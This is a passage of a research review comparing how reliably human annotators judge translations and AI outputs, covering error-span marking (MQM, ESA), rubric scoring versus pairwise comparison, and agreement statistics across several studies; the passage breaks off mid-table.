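Stymne and Ahrenberg also counted where the remaining disagreements lay. Of 597 errors, both had marked 266 in the same place with the same category, and 44 in the same place with different categories. Only one of them had marked the other 287 there. Some of those were the same error marked in a different position, because matches rose to 322 when the two ignored position. But category confusion was clearly the smaller problem. They disagreed more often about seriousness, giving different ratings to 39% of the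 errors that both had located, though rarely by more than one step on a four-step scale.

This weakens the claim that finer labels create the noise. If one of two annotators misses an error, they will probably disagree about the overall score as well. Span marking makes that disagreement visible and adds disagreement about severity and type.

Asking annotators to locate errors adds more disagreement for some kinds of error than for others. In German–English translations, Lommel and colleagues found that annotators placed word-order errors in different spots in 24.2% of instances, but disagreed about whether the sentence had such an error in only 8.9%. They usually agreed that the order was wrong but not about which words to move. Mistranslations showed the opposite pattern, with disagreement about position in 4.4% of instances and about whether the sentence contained one in 27.1%. Average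 word-level kappa across all four language pairs was only 0.30.

Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, avoided the boundary problem by measuring agreement per sentence. Two annotators marked 100 English–Croatian sentences from each of three systems. Cohen's kappa was 0.64 on whether a sentence contained any error and 0.51 when the error type also had to match. For individual error types, it ranged from 0.00 for spelling to 0.72 for untranslated words. The spelling figure means little because there were hardly any spelling errors. Agreement was higher on untranslated words than on whether there was any error at all. A narrow category can be easier to label than a broad one if it is obvious when it applies, and an English word left in a Croatian sentence is hard to miss. The annotators occasionally discussed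 difficult sentences, so all these values may be somewhat high.

Annotators also agreed less on the best system's translations. Kappa on whether a sentence had any error was 0.51, compared with 0.80 for the worst system. Klubička and colleagues suspect that the best system's errors were subtler and more open to debate.

The newest figures come from *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026). They are based on three independent rounds of MQM on English–German and Chinese–English translations from the 2023 WMT, an annual machine translation competition.

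| What has to match | F1 between annotators |
| --- | --- |
| Spans overlap by at least one character | 0.51 |
| The characters inside the spans | 0.43 |
| Spans overlap, both major | 0.45 |
| Spans overlap, both minor | 0.33 |
| Spans overlap, both mistranslation | 0.37 |
| Spans overlap, both omission | 0.36 |
| Spans overlap, both awkward style | 0.19 |
| Spans overlap, both grammar | 0.18 |
| No error anywhere in the segment | 0.10 |

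Even on the loosest test, about half the marks have no counterpart. Requiring boundaries to match lowers agreement relatively little (from 0.51 to 0.43), and requiring categories to match lowers it more. Part of the drop for categories is automatic, because two unrelated marks can overlap by accident but will less often have the same category too. The last row is less alarming than it looks because most of these segments are long, and in several paragraphs of nearly perfect translation, one annotator will usually find something to call a minor error.

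*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this pattern. It reports an average agreement of 0.555 (Krippendorff's alpha) on spans but only 0.321 (Cohen's kappa) on whole segments. The annotators had reviewed their disagreements in two rounds of training, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Yan and colleagues found the same gap when they recalculated agreement on older English–German data. Alpha and kappa are different coefficients, and here they were calculated on different items, so the gap doesn't show that annotators agree better on spans.

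### Taking the categories away

If categories add noise, removing them should reduce it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Error Span Annotation* with ESA, which has no categories and lets annotators set the overall score with a slider. The English–German translations came from 12 systems and one human translator. Eight bilingual speakers used ESA, and ten translators later repeated the ESA round. Another ten professionals, all experienced with MQM, used MQM. Under both methods, annotators were told that highlighting the rough area of an error was enough.

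Kocmi and colleagues also asked annotators to judge the same translations again two months later. The MQM professionals marked an error that overlapped with their earlier one in only 29.3% of cases. They gave the same severity in 16.9% of all cases, and the same severity and subcategory in 8.4%. Most of the inconsistency again came from whether they marked an error at all.

ESA was faster. The median time per segment, averaged across annotators, was 34 seconds, compared with 49 for MQM. The medians over all annotations together were closer, at 29 and 38 seconds. ESA also did better on most measures of agreement:

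| Measure | Same annotator, ESA | Same annotator, MQM | Different annotators, ESA | Different annotators, MQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Kendall correlation of scores | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Recall of segments with any error | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |
| Recall of segments with a major error | 82.6% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 62.9% |

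The exception is the Kendall correlation for the same annotator, where MQM did better. Kendall depends only on the order of the scores, while a few segments with extreme scores can change Pearson a lot. This evidence doesn't establish that ESA makes individual annotators more consistent.

The comparison between different annotators is unfair to MQM, although it looks more decisive. The two MQM groups marked such different numbers of errors that they would have agreed poorly under any method. Kocmi and colleagues compared their own professionals with the 2023 WMT annotators, who had used a different tool and seen the translations in a different order. The WMT group marked 3.37 errors per segment and the new group 0.53, a gap that Kocmi and colleagues describe as sevenfold. For ESA, they compared two groups of their own, which used the same interface and marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment.

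ESA also drops MQM's categories and adds the slider. The correlations compare slider scores with formula scores, so either change could explain them. The recall figures depend only on the marks. For the same annotator, ESA's recall is about 8 points higher than MQM's for errors of any kind, but almost the same for major errors. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the MQM annotators skipped some minor errors to avoid classifying them. If so, categories add noise partly by making annotators less willing to report the errors they notice.

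In the table, ESA scores from different annotators correlated better than ESA scores from the same annotator on two occasions, the reverse of what one would expect. Perhaps people were less careful the second time, which would also make the 29.3% for MQM look worse than it should.

Annotators often disagree on ESA marks too, even though ESA has no error categories. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a 59% overlap between the errors that different ESA annotators found. On ESA data from WMT's 2025 competition, Almaghout and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.45 for overlapping spans, 0.32 for major errors and 0.23 for minor ones. These scores are lower than the MQM figures from 2023, but they cover 14 language pairs, some with few qualified annotators, so the gap doesn't show which method gives better agreement. Agreement on the slider scores was also mostly low. It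 exceeded 0.90 for Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety, and the annotators gave them zero.

### Why the slider did better than the marks

Kocmi and colleagues scored the same ESA annotations in two ways, with the slider and by applying the MQM formula to the marks. They compared both sets of scores with the ranking from WMT's 2023 MQM annotations. The slider scores put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as this reference, the same share as the new MQM round. The formula scores agreed with the reference less often than either. The reference ranking was also calculated from marks with a formula, so if anything it should have favored the formula scores.

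This complicates the argument that a fixed formula removes the noise of private weighing, because the annotators' private weights weren't the problem here. Kocmi and colleagues found that the formula that best predicted the slider scores weighted a major error 4.8 times as heavily as a minor one, almost the same as the standard 5. But the number of major errors correlated at only −0.52 with the slider score, so much of the score came from something else.

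Some of it probably came from flaws that annotators didn't mark. The ESA tutorial includes a correct but unnatural translation, for which annotators should mark nothing and set the slider to about 70. The formula would give that translation a perfect score. The scores of individual segments offer some support for this explanation, because the slider's advantage over the formula was larger in the group that marked fewer errors. In the group that marked 0.45 errors per segment, the slider's correlation with the reference was 0.227 and the formula's was 0.170. In the group that marked 1.00, the correlations were 0.250 and 0.236.

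Annotators can also mark one flaw twice. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The correct verb also needs a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked two words for one mistake. The formula penalizes both, but the annotator could see that they were part of the same mistake and gave the sentence a score of 70.

Kocmi and colleagues also point out that the formula doesn't account for text length. If a text with two major errors is repeated, its score falls from −10 to −20, although its quality hasn't changed. The objection is fair in principle, but length probably explains little here. Dividing the error counts by length weakened their correlation with the slider scores, from −0.52 to −0.37 for major errors.

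Their main explanation is that marking errors first makes the annotator's score more accurate, because the errors are visible during scoring. Older WMT scores from annotators who hadn't marked errors did agree less well with the reference ranking, but those scores came from a different campaign with different annotators, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of marking.

Annotators using the slider must still decide for themselves what 70 means. *Contrastive ESA* narrows that choice by allowing only steps of 5 and describing each range in words. A score from 65 to 80, for instance, means the translation needs light proofreading.

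### Averages and fixed units

The main reply to the critics is that noisy marks can still give a reliable ranking of systems. In a 2024 study by Riley and colleagues, pairs of translators ranked 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems using MQM. On a single document, the average Kendall correlation between two translators' rankings was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that both had marked, it rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Excluding ties, the share of system pairs that two translators ordered the same way rose from 70% to about 85% for German, and from about 65% to 93% for Chinese.

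Averaging works because many of the disagreements are unrelated to which system produced the text. A harsh translator who marks every system's output will lower all the scores, but the ranking can stay the same. The two annotators in the study by Klubička and colleagues ranked the three systems in the same order, although their error counts differed: 317 and 264 for the worst system, 276 and 199 for the middle one, and 178 and 132 for the best.

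But Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs 951 segment ratings for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. They also found that scores based only on major errors, or only on accuracy errors, ranked the systems almost exactly as the full score did. So if a developer only wants a ranking, most of the detail is unnecessary. Averaging over a thousand segments doesn't make any individual mark more trustworthy, which matters if the developer wants to train a model on which phrases are wrong or list a system's typical mistakes.

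Some annotation procedures can improve the marks themselves. In the re-annotation study by Riley and colleagues, character-level F1 between professionals was 0.31 to 0.35, and it rose when annotators revised finished marks. Song and colleagues got more consistent spans by showing annotators two translations side by side.

Fixed units, such as the clauses that Krishna and colleagues used, mean that annotators don't have to choose boundaries. But annotators who agree on a unit can still disagree about the details inside it, as with Wu and colleagues' highlights. In one Spanish sentence from Lommel and colleagues, two translators had a kappa of 0.53 on words but agreed perfectly when only the types of error in the sentence counted. They did mean the same errors there, but in other sentences they could have marked two unrelated mistranslations and still have counted as agreeing. Shorter units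 reduce this risk, but someone has to decide in advance where to divide the text, and a flaw such as bad word order may not fit inside any one unit.

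## The case for comparing whole outputs

An annotator who only says which of two outputs is better doesn't have to draw boundaries, pick categories or decide what 70 out of 100 means. Advocates of pairwise comparison consider it the most reliable judgment people can give, and argue that people can compare two things more reliably than they can place either one on a scale. They also argue that experts recognize good work by qualities they couldn't have listed beforehand, so narrow questions will miss some of what matters.

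### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The claim about scales usually goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always pick the same one. He therefore assumed that the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that a person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The distance between the typical values S₁ and S₂ is then

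S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, r is the correlation between them, and x converts the share of times the person picks sample 1 into a distance on the normal curve (0 for 50%, 1 for 84%). With enough comparisons, a researcher can place every sample on a scale without anyone scoring them. The Bradley–Terry formula also produces such a scale, using a slightly different curve.

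The correlation decides whether it helps to see the samples together. Thurstone described two effects that pull it in opposite directions. A person in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes r positive, and the mood cancels out. But an unusually fine sample can make its neighbor look worse, which makes r negative. Suppose the typical values are one standard deviation apart and both impressions vary equally:

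| Correlation between the two impressions | Share of comparisons in which the better sample wins |
| --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 94% |

For complex material such as handwriting, Thurstone thought it safe to assume a correlation of zero. A comparison is then as noisy as the difference between two impressions formed on separate days, so his model gives comparison no advantage for such material. Any advantage has to come from avoiding the problems with scores. Five points may be too few to record a small difference, an annotator's standards may drift during the day, and two annotators may mean different things by a 4. The last problem disappears if a researcher only compares scores from the same annotator.

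Thurstone's paper contains no experiment testing comparisons against ratings, and education researchers still argue over whether the claim is true. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs object in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) that advocates of comparative judgement treat its psychological basis superficially, even though schools and exam boards are starting to use it in high-stakes tests. Jones and Inglis replied in *The validity of comparative judgement* (2023) by summarizing evidence from their own decade of research on the method.

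### Fifty-one lawyers and 30 legal tasks

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested comparisons against rubrics in law, where the argument about expertise is most plausible. They suggest that experienced lawyers recognize persuasive force or strategic judgment but find such qualities hard to list in advance.

Agreement between lawyers couldn't show which method was more accurate. As Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, comparisons measure how often judgments are similar, not how often they are correct. Court results are also a poor standard, since a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad. Yang and colleagues therefore had a model write outputs meant to be better or worse, and checked which method ranked them in the intended order.

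The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting questions for jury selection and summarizing a credit agreement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs and was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities at once, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judged the outputs. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs. Each lawyer alternated between the methods from task to task, so none judged the same task both ways. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which had 2 to 26 criteria and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

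The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favored the output from the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubric figure in the second row, Yang and colleagues checked whether a lawyer gave more points to the output from the higher level, and counted ties as half. They compared only scores from the same lawyer, so differences in harshness between lawyers can't explain why the rubrics did badly. The gap of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

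### Why pooling widens the gap

The first row of the table shows a huge difference and the second a modest one, mainly because the first pools many lawyers. About 17 lawyers judged each task by each method. If each of them independently favors the better output with probability 0.669, the probability that a majority favors it is

Σ (k = 9 to 17) C(17, k) × 0.669ᵏ × 0.331¹⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.93

The results came close to this. Pooled comparisons ranked good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%.

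The same calculation with 0.542 gives only 0.64, and the rubrics did slightly worse, putting between 53% and 60% of tasks in the right order. Yang and colleagues point out that adding more lawyers can't make up for a flawed rubric. If the criteria don't measure what makes one output better than another, the average score converges on the wrong order.

Using rank correlation exaggerates the difference further. It runs from −1 to 1, so a method that orders pairs correctly with probability p gets a correlation of roughly 2p − 1. The single judgments would therefore score 0.34 and 0.08, a gap of 0.26. Pooling roughly triples the gap to 0.76. The pooled figure matters to a developer who can afford 17 lawyers per task, but a developer with one lawyer per pair will get the intended answer about two times in three.

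Education researchers have had a similar argument about statistics. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* tests Benton and Gallacher's claim that "fancy statistics" explain much of comparative judgement's apparent advantage. It replaces modeled scores with raw ones in published studies and finds that the raw scores were less reliable or less valid in only about a fifth of cases. The choice of statistical model therefore usually matters little, though each output still needs several judgments.

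The lawyers often disagreed in their comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that a lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time. Any two lawyers matched 55.3% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Independent judgments that are right 66.9% of the time would produce about the same figures (for any two lawyers, 0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). Because the lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs, these figures measure agreement about levels, and agreement on identical pairs might be higher. On the 206 occasions when several lawyers scored the same output with a rubric, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442. Despite the frequent disagreement, the comparisons reflected the intended quality better than the rubric scores, which hardly reflected it.

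### Longer outputs

The most serious objection to the result is that the better outputs were almost always longer. A lawyer who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The median excellent output was about twice as long as the intermediate one for the same task.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer by about as much as it had previously been shorter. The excellent output had won 70.3% of the original comparisons. Now it won 43.7%. If being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else has changed, the two results split into a part due to quality (Q) and a part that goes with length (L):

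50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length is associated with about 66% of the original advantage above chance (13.3 / 20.3). The 95% interval for that share is wide, about 44% to 94%, because the follow-up included few lawyers.

The length component is slightly larger than the 12.7-point gap between comparisons and rubrics. We can't conclude that the gap would vanish if all outputs were equally long, because longer outputs may also satisfy more criteria, and Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the rubric scoring with reversed lengths. They also warn that a preference for longer outputs isn't necessarily a bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker output to make it longer may have improved it. But the follow-up doesn't show whether the lawyers were recognizing expertise or just favoring length.

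The short judgment times add to this doubt. Half the original pairs differed by roughly 600 words or more. At an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, reading the extra words alone would take over two minutes. The lawyers saw each output in two comparisons, so they had often read some of the text already. Still, their comparisons matched the intended order more often when they spent longer than the median time, at 70.8% against 64.9% for quicker comparisons.

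### Prompted quality and weak rubrics

The differences between outputs were also artificial, because the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real legal work is often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. A holistic judgment is easier when one output is better on every quality. Yang and colleagues also tested mixed outputs, but only with AI models as judges. The intended order is also an imperfect standard. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to pick the better output, it chose excellent over good 69 times in 100 and good over intermediate 67 times. They had avoided a setup with clearer differences because it might have made comparisons trivially easy.

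The rubrics may have been poorly suited to this test. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For excellent against good, the better output got more points on a criterion in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. In the five rubrics they examined in detail, most of the criteria concerned completeness, which was only one of the six qualities that the instructions had varied. The rubrics worked better in litigation, with a mean rank correlation of 0.429, than in transactional work, where it was −0.094. If rubrics failed for the same reason everywhere, their results shouldn't vary this much between types of task, so better criteria might have helped. Comparisons beat these rubrics, but the experiment doesn't show that they would beat every rubric.

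The results also give little support to the idea that lawyers recognize good work through expertise that is hard to list. If they did, choosing freely should help the most senior lawyers most. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the output from the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons and scored it higher on the rubric in 50.6%. For lawyers with four to seven years' experience, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, who may have valued something other than what the instructions asked for.

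### Paintings and captions

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of artificial quality by using real paintings. They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert judged 50 paintings in one category, such as landscapes, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs, with ties allowed. They then derived one ranking from each expert's ratings and another from the comparisons, and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical.

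The average W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger on subjective qualities such as artistic conception. But each expert rated a painting only once per quality and saw it in about 24 comparisons, so averaging alone should make the comparisons steadier. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equalized, which is better evidence for judging paintings side by side than the raw gap is. It is weaker evidence about how fine-grained the labels should be, because four of the five comparisons concerned a single quality.

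Zhao and colleagues kept the ratings because comparisons only give an order, in which the best painting comes first whether the collection is weak or strong. They therefore used paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed closely to fix points on the 1-to-5 scale, and placed the other paintings between those points by comparison.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller test with eight participants. Each rated ten image captions from 1 to 5, then made ten comparisons between captions of different images and ten between two captions of the same image. To compare the methods, Minni and colleagues turned each person's ratings into choices and left out ties.

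| Task | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Average time per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings, converted to choices | 85% | 0.69 | 10.2 seconds |
| Captions of different images | 95% | 0.85 | 9.5 seconds |
| Two captions of the same image | 90% | 0.78 | 9.5 seconds |

The comparisons look more reliable, but many were easy. In the original dataset's ratings, captions of different images differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale. Captions of the same image differed by an average of 1.16 points, and participants agreed less when comparing them. Each task had only ten questions, so one person could also change the result. One participant, who answered two questions differently from everybody else, accounted for all the disagreement about captions of different images. Comparisons saved almost no time here, perhaps because participants had twice as much to read. However,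 Minni and colleagues cite a study of art judgments in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

### How often people agree on the better output

Agreement is lower on the long answers that developers need to judge. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected expert preferences on 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Three experts judged each pair and had to choose one report. All the experts had at least a master's degree and had passed a trial round. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (Fleiss's kappa 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts.

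These experts had good instructions. They were to read both reports in full, avoid favoring the longer one, and give priority to specified qualities when the reports had different strengths. But the pairs were hard to compare because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question.

Two studies of shorter chatbot answers found somewhat lower raw agreement. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one annotator's choices with the majority choice of three others. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had two students judge each pair. Both studies let annotators say that neither answer was better.

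| Study | What annotators compared | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports, no ties | 71.4% | 0.43 (Fleiss's kappa) |
| Bansal and colleagues | Chatbot answers, ties allowed | 62.7%, with half credit when only one side chose a tie | Not reported |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot answers, ties allowed | 59% | 0.40 (weighted kappa) |
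| Yang and colleagues | Legal outputs, no ties, mostly different versions | 55.3% | Not comparable |
| Minni and colleagues | Two captions of one image, no ties | 90% | 0.78 (Cohen's kappa) |

Apart from the captions, comparisons still leave plenty of disagreement, and we can't determine its source from the figures. Agreement of 71.4% would arise if every pair of reports were moderately hard and each expert picked the better one 83% of the time. It would also arise if 43% of pairs were obvious and the experts chose at random on the rest. In either case, three experts would be unanimous on about 57% of pairs, so the data from Lv and colleagues fit both explanations.

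If every pair is moderately hard, more experts would settle most of them, but if more than half are coin tosses, extra votes would not help with those pairs. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model that learns from their labels. That is right under the coin-toss explanation, but if the pairs are all moderately hard, a model that always identified the better report would match the majority label about 92% of the time.

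### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal and colleagues also showed that the choice of method can change which answer is judged better. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, independently, direct comparisons of the same answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. Across 500 pairs, the ratings and the comparisons gave the same result (first answer better, second answer better or tie) only 40.6% of the time. Given how often each result occurred, chance alone would produce about 33% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.11.

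In most of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other did not. Ratings tied on 40.8% of pairs and comparisons on 30.9%. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both gave a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

Some conflicts arose because annotators applied different standards. In one case, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those giving ratings marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points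 and the rating-trained model 5.0. A developer's conclusion about which training data to buy would therefore have depended on how people judged the answers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people use both methods, so that differences between annotators could not explain disagreement between the methods. Thirty-three graduate students rated answers from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, at different times and in a different order, on 720 pairs from a dataset Anthropic published. The students' ratings matched their own comparisons in 60% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.50, so individuals are also inconsistent across methods.

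Students agreed with one another about as much when they rated answers as when they compared them directly. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences, two students agreed 54% of the time (weighted kappa 0.38), compared with 59% (0.40) for direct comparisons. On the full scales, which also record how much better an answer is, agreement was slightly higher for ratings, with a kappa of 0.48 against 0.43. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation, so students could disagree about what they were judging in either format.

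Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether annotators disagreed on the same pairs in both formats. Disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement in the other, and only about a quarter of the most disputed pairs were the same. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the annotators than on the answers. But each pair had only two annotators, so which pairs looked disputed depended heavily on chance, and the correlation could have been weak even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats. When they pooled the labels from both formats on the pairs where comparisons had diverged most, Krippendorff's alpha was still −0.11, so adding a second kind of label from the same two people had not settled which answer was better.

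## Is it the finer label or the side-by-side view that helps?

In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers recovered the intended order better by comparing whole outputs than by scoring each one with a rubric. In the study by Wu and colleagues, annotators agreed more when they marked errors in a single answer than when they compared whole answers. Both studies collected fine-grained labels on one output at a time and holistic labels on pairs, so we can't tell whether the fineness of the labels or the side-by-side view caused either of these seemingly conflicting results. Yang and colleagues name both the ease of comparing and the limits of fixed criteria as possible causes, and say their design can't fully separate them.

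To separate the two factors, researchers have to change one and keep the other constant. Zhao and colleagues did this with paintings, which their experts rated and compared both overall and on single qualities. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, did it with short texts that computer systems had generated from structured data. Most other studies cover only two or three of the four combinations:

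| | Output seen alone | Output seen beside others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged as a whole | Bansal and colleagues; Dsouza and Kovatchev; Minni and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; Novikova and colleagues | The same five; Song and colleagues; CH-Wang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| Judged finely | Song and colleagues; *Contrastive ESA*; Zhao and colleagues; Novikova and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | Song and colleagues; *Contrastive ESA*; Zhao and colleagues; Novikova and colleagues; CH-Wang and colleagues |

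In law, the bottom right cell is still empty because, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, nobody has tested comparisons in which the grader gives a reason for each criterion. CH-Wang and colleagues always showed two answers, with or without highlighting, but compared only how long the two tasks took. They also wonder whether the second answer was necessary, or whether it just forced annotators to read carefully.

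### Marking errors in one translation or two

Song and colleagues chose five pairs of translation systems in each language direction. The systems in a pair were of similar quality, because small differences are the hardest to judge. The same three translators judged each document with MQM on one translation, MQM on two, and plain ranking of two. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with Chinese–English first and English–German second:

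| | One translation | Two side by side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No error marking | Not tested | 0.238 / 0.240 |
| MQM | 0.218 / 0.235 | 0.251 / 0.359 |

With MQM, seeing a second translation raised alpha by 0.03 for Chinese–English and 0.12 for English–German. With two translations on the screen, marking errors raised it by 0.01 and 0.12, respectively. Both changes therefore helped in English–German, by about the same amount. Comparing only ordinary MQM with ranking would hide this, because their English–German alphas are nearly the same (0.235 and 0.240). Switching from MQM to ranking adds a second translation but removes the error marks, so the two effects cancel out.

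The Chinese–English differences are small, and the larger English–German ones come from only 104 segments. Song and colleagues say the side-by-side methods did not significantly raise agreement among experts. They dropped every Chinese–English segment judged by one translator who had marked far more errors than the others, which left 220 of 377. The gain in agreement from showing a second translation was clearer for the top two systems, where alpha rose from 0.156 to 0.241 in Chinese–English and from 0.115 to 0.264 in English–German.

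No annotator in this experiment gave an overall score to a translation shown by itself, so we can't tell whether marking errors helps annotators who see one translation at a time or only those who can compare two.

Song and colleagues estimate that ranking translations without marking errors cost about a third less than MQM. It gave the same winner as MQM in nine of the ten system pairs. In the tenth, the difference was significant under both forms of MQM but not under ranking. The translators had ranked those two systems' translations as equally good 37% of the time.

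### Marking the same error twice

If two translations contain the same wrong phrase, an annotator should mark it in both. To test this, Song and colleagues looked for errors that a translator had marked in wording that two translations shared. They then checked whether the same translator had marked the same span in the other translation. They did this for systems that had shared a screen in the side-by-side condition and for systems that hadn't:

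| | MQM on one translation | MQM side by side | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese–English, same screen | 26.8% | 67.5% | 40.7 |
| Chinese–English, different screens | 26.8% | 46.9% | 20.1 |
| English–German, same screen | 45.1% | 78.7% | 33.6 |
| English–German, different screens | 45.6% | 63.5% | 17.9 |

This effect is much bigger than the change in alpha, but about half of it also appears for translations that were never shown together. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general. Practice could also explain it, because the ordinary MQM marks date from 2023 and the side-by-side marks from 2024, which gave the translators another year of experience. Only the other half of the gain, about 21 points for Chinese–English and 16 for English–German, clearly comes from having both translations in view.

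The measure also covers only how consistent each translator was with their own marking. In Chinese–English, that consistency more than doubled while agreement between translators hardly changed, so most of their disagreement must have had another source. More consistent marking did remove some false differences, since the share of segment pairs with equal scores rose from 7.4% to 16.6%.

### Overall quality and single qualities

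Novikova and colleagues' study has the combination that is missing from the translation experiment. Crowd workers judged the texts on three qualities, in separate tasks. In one version they scored a single text relative to a reference text with a fixed score, and in another they scored the outputs of three systems together. The figures are intraclass correlations, which measure agreement on numerical scores and equal 1 when it is perfect:

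| Quality judged | One text at a time | Three texts together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Seeing the texts together raised agreement every time, by 0.03 to 0.15. A narrower question helped only in some cases. Workers agreed more on informativeness than on overall quality, but much less on naturalness. Workers who scored a single text also saw a reference text, so the table may understate the benefit of comparison. For overall quality, the way the questions were grouped mattered more than either factor. When workers scored three texts together but answered all three questions in one task, agreement on overall quality was only 0.10.

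The painting experts also agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them, both on overall quality and on specific qualities. In one analysis by Zhao and colleagues, comparing raised Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, most for overall quality (by 0.275) and least for coloration (by 0.181), with the other three qualities in between. Part of this gain may come from the five-point rating scale, which leaves many of the 50 paintings in a category tied. Spearman's correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings, but Kendall's rank correlation, which treats ties differently, was 0.552 and 0.532. The experts also rated every painting before they compared any, so they knew the paintings better when they made the comparisons.

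Comparison can fail on a narrow question if the outputs hardly differ. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), annotators judged coherence more reliably by ranking summaries than by scoring them, but this was not true for repetition. Most of the summaries had little or no repetition, and the annotators weren't allowed ties, so they may have ranked them almost at random.

### One to four translations on a screen

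In *Contrastive ESA*, professional translators marked and scored English–Japanese translations from nine systems and one human, covering 97 segments in 38 documents. For each document, an annotator saw all the translations either one, two, three or four at a time.

| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Mean gap between annotators | Mean gap between one annotator's repeated scores | Gap between best and worst system |
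| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 22.4 points |
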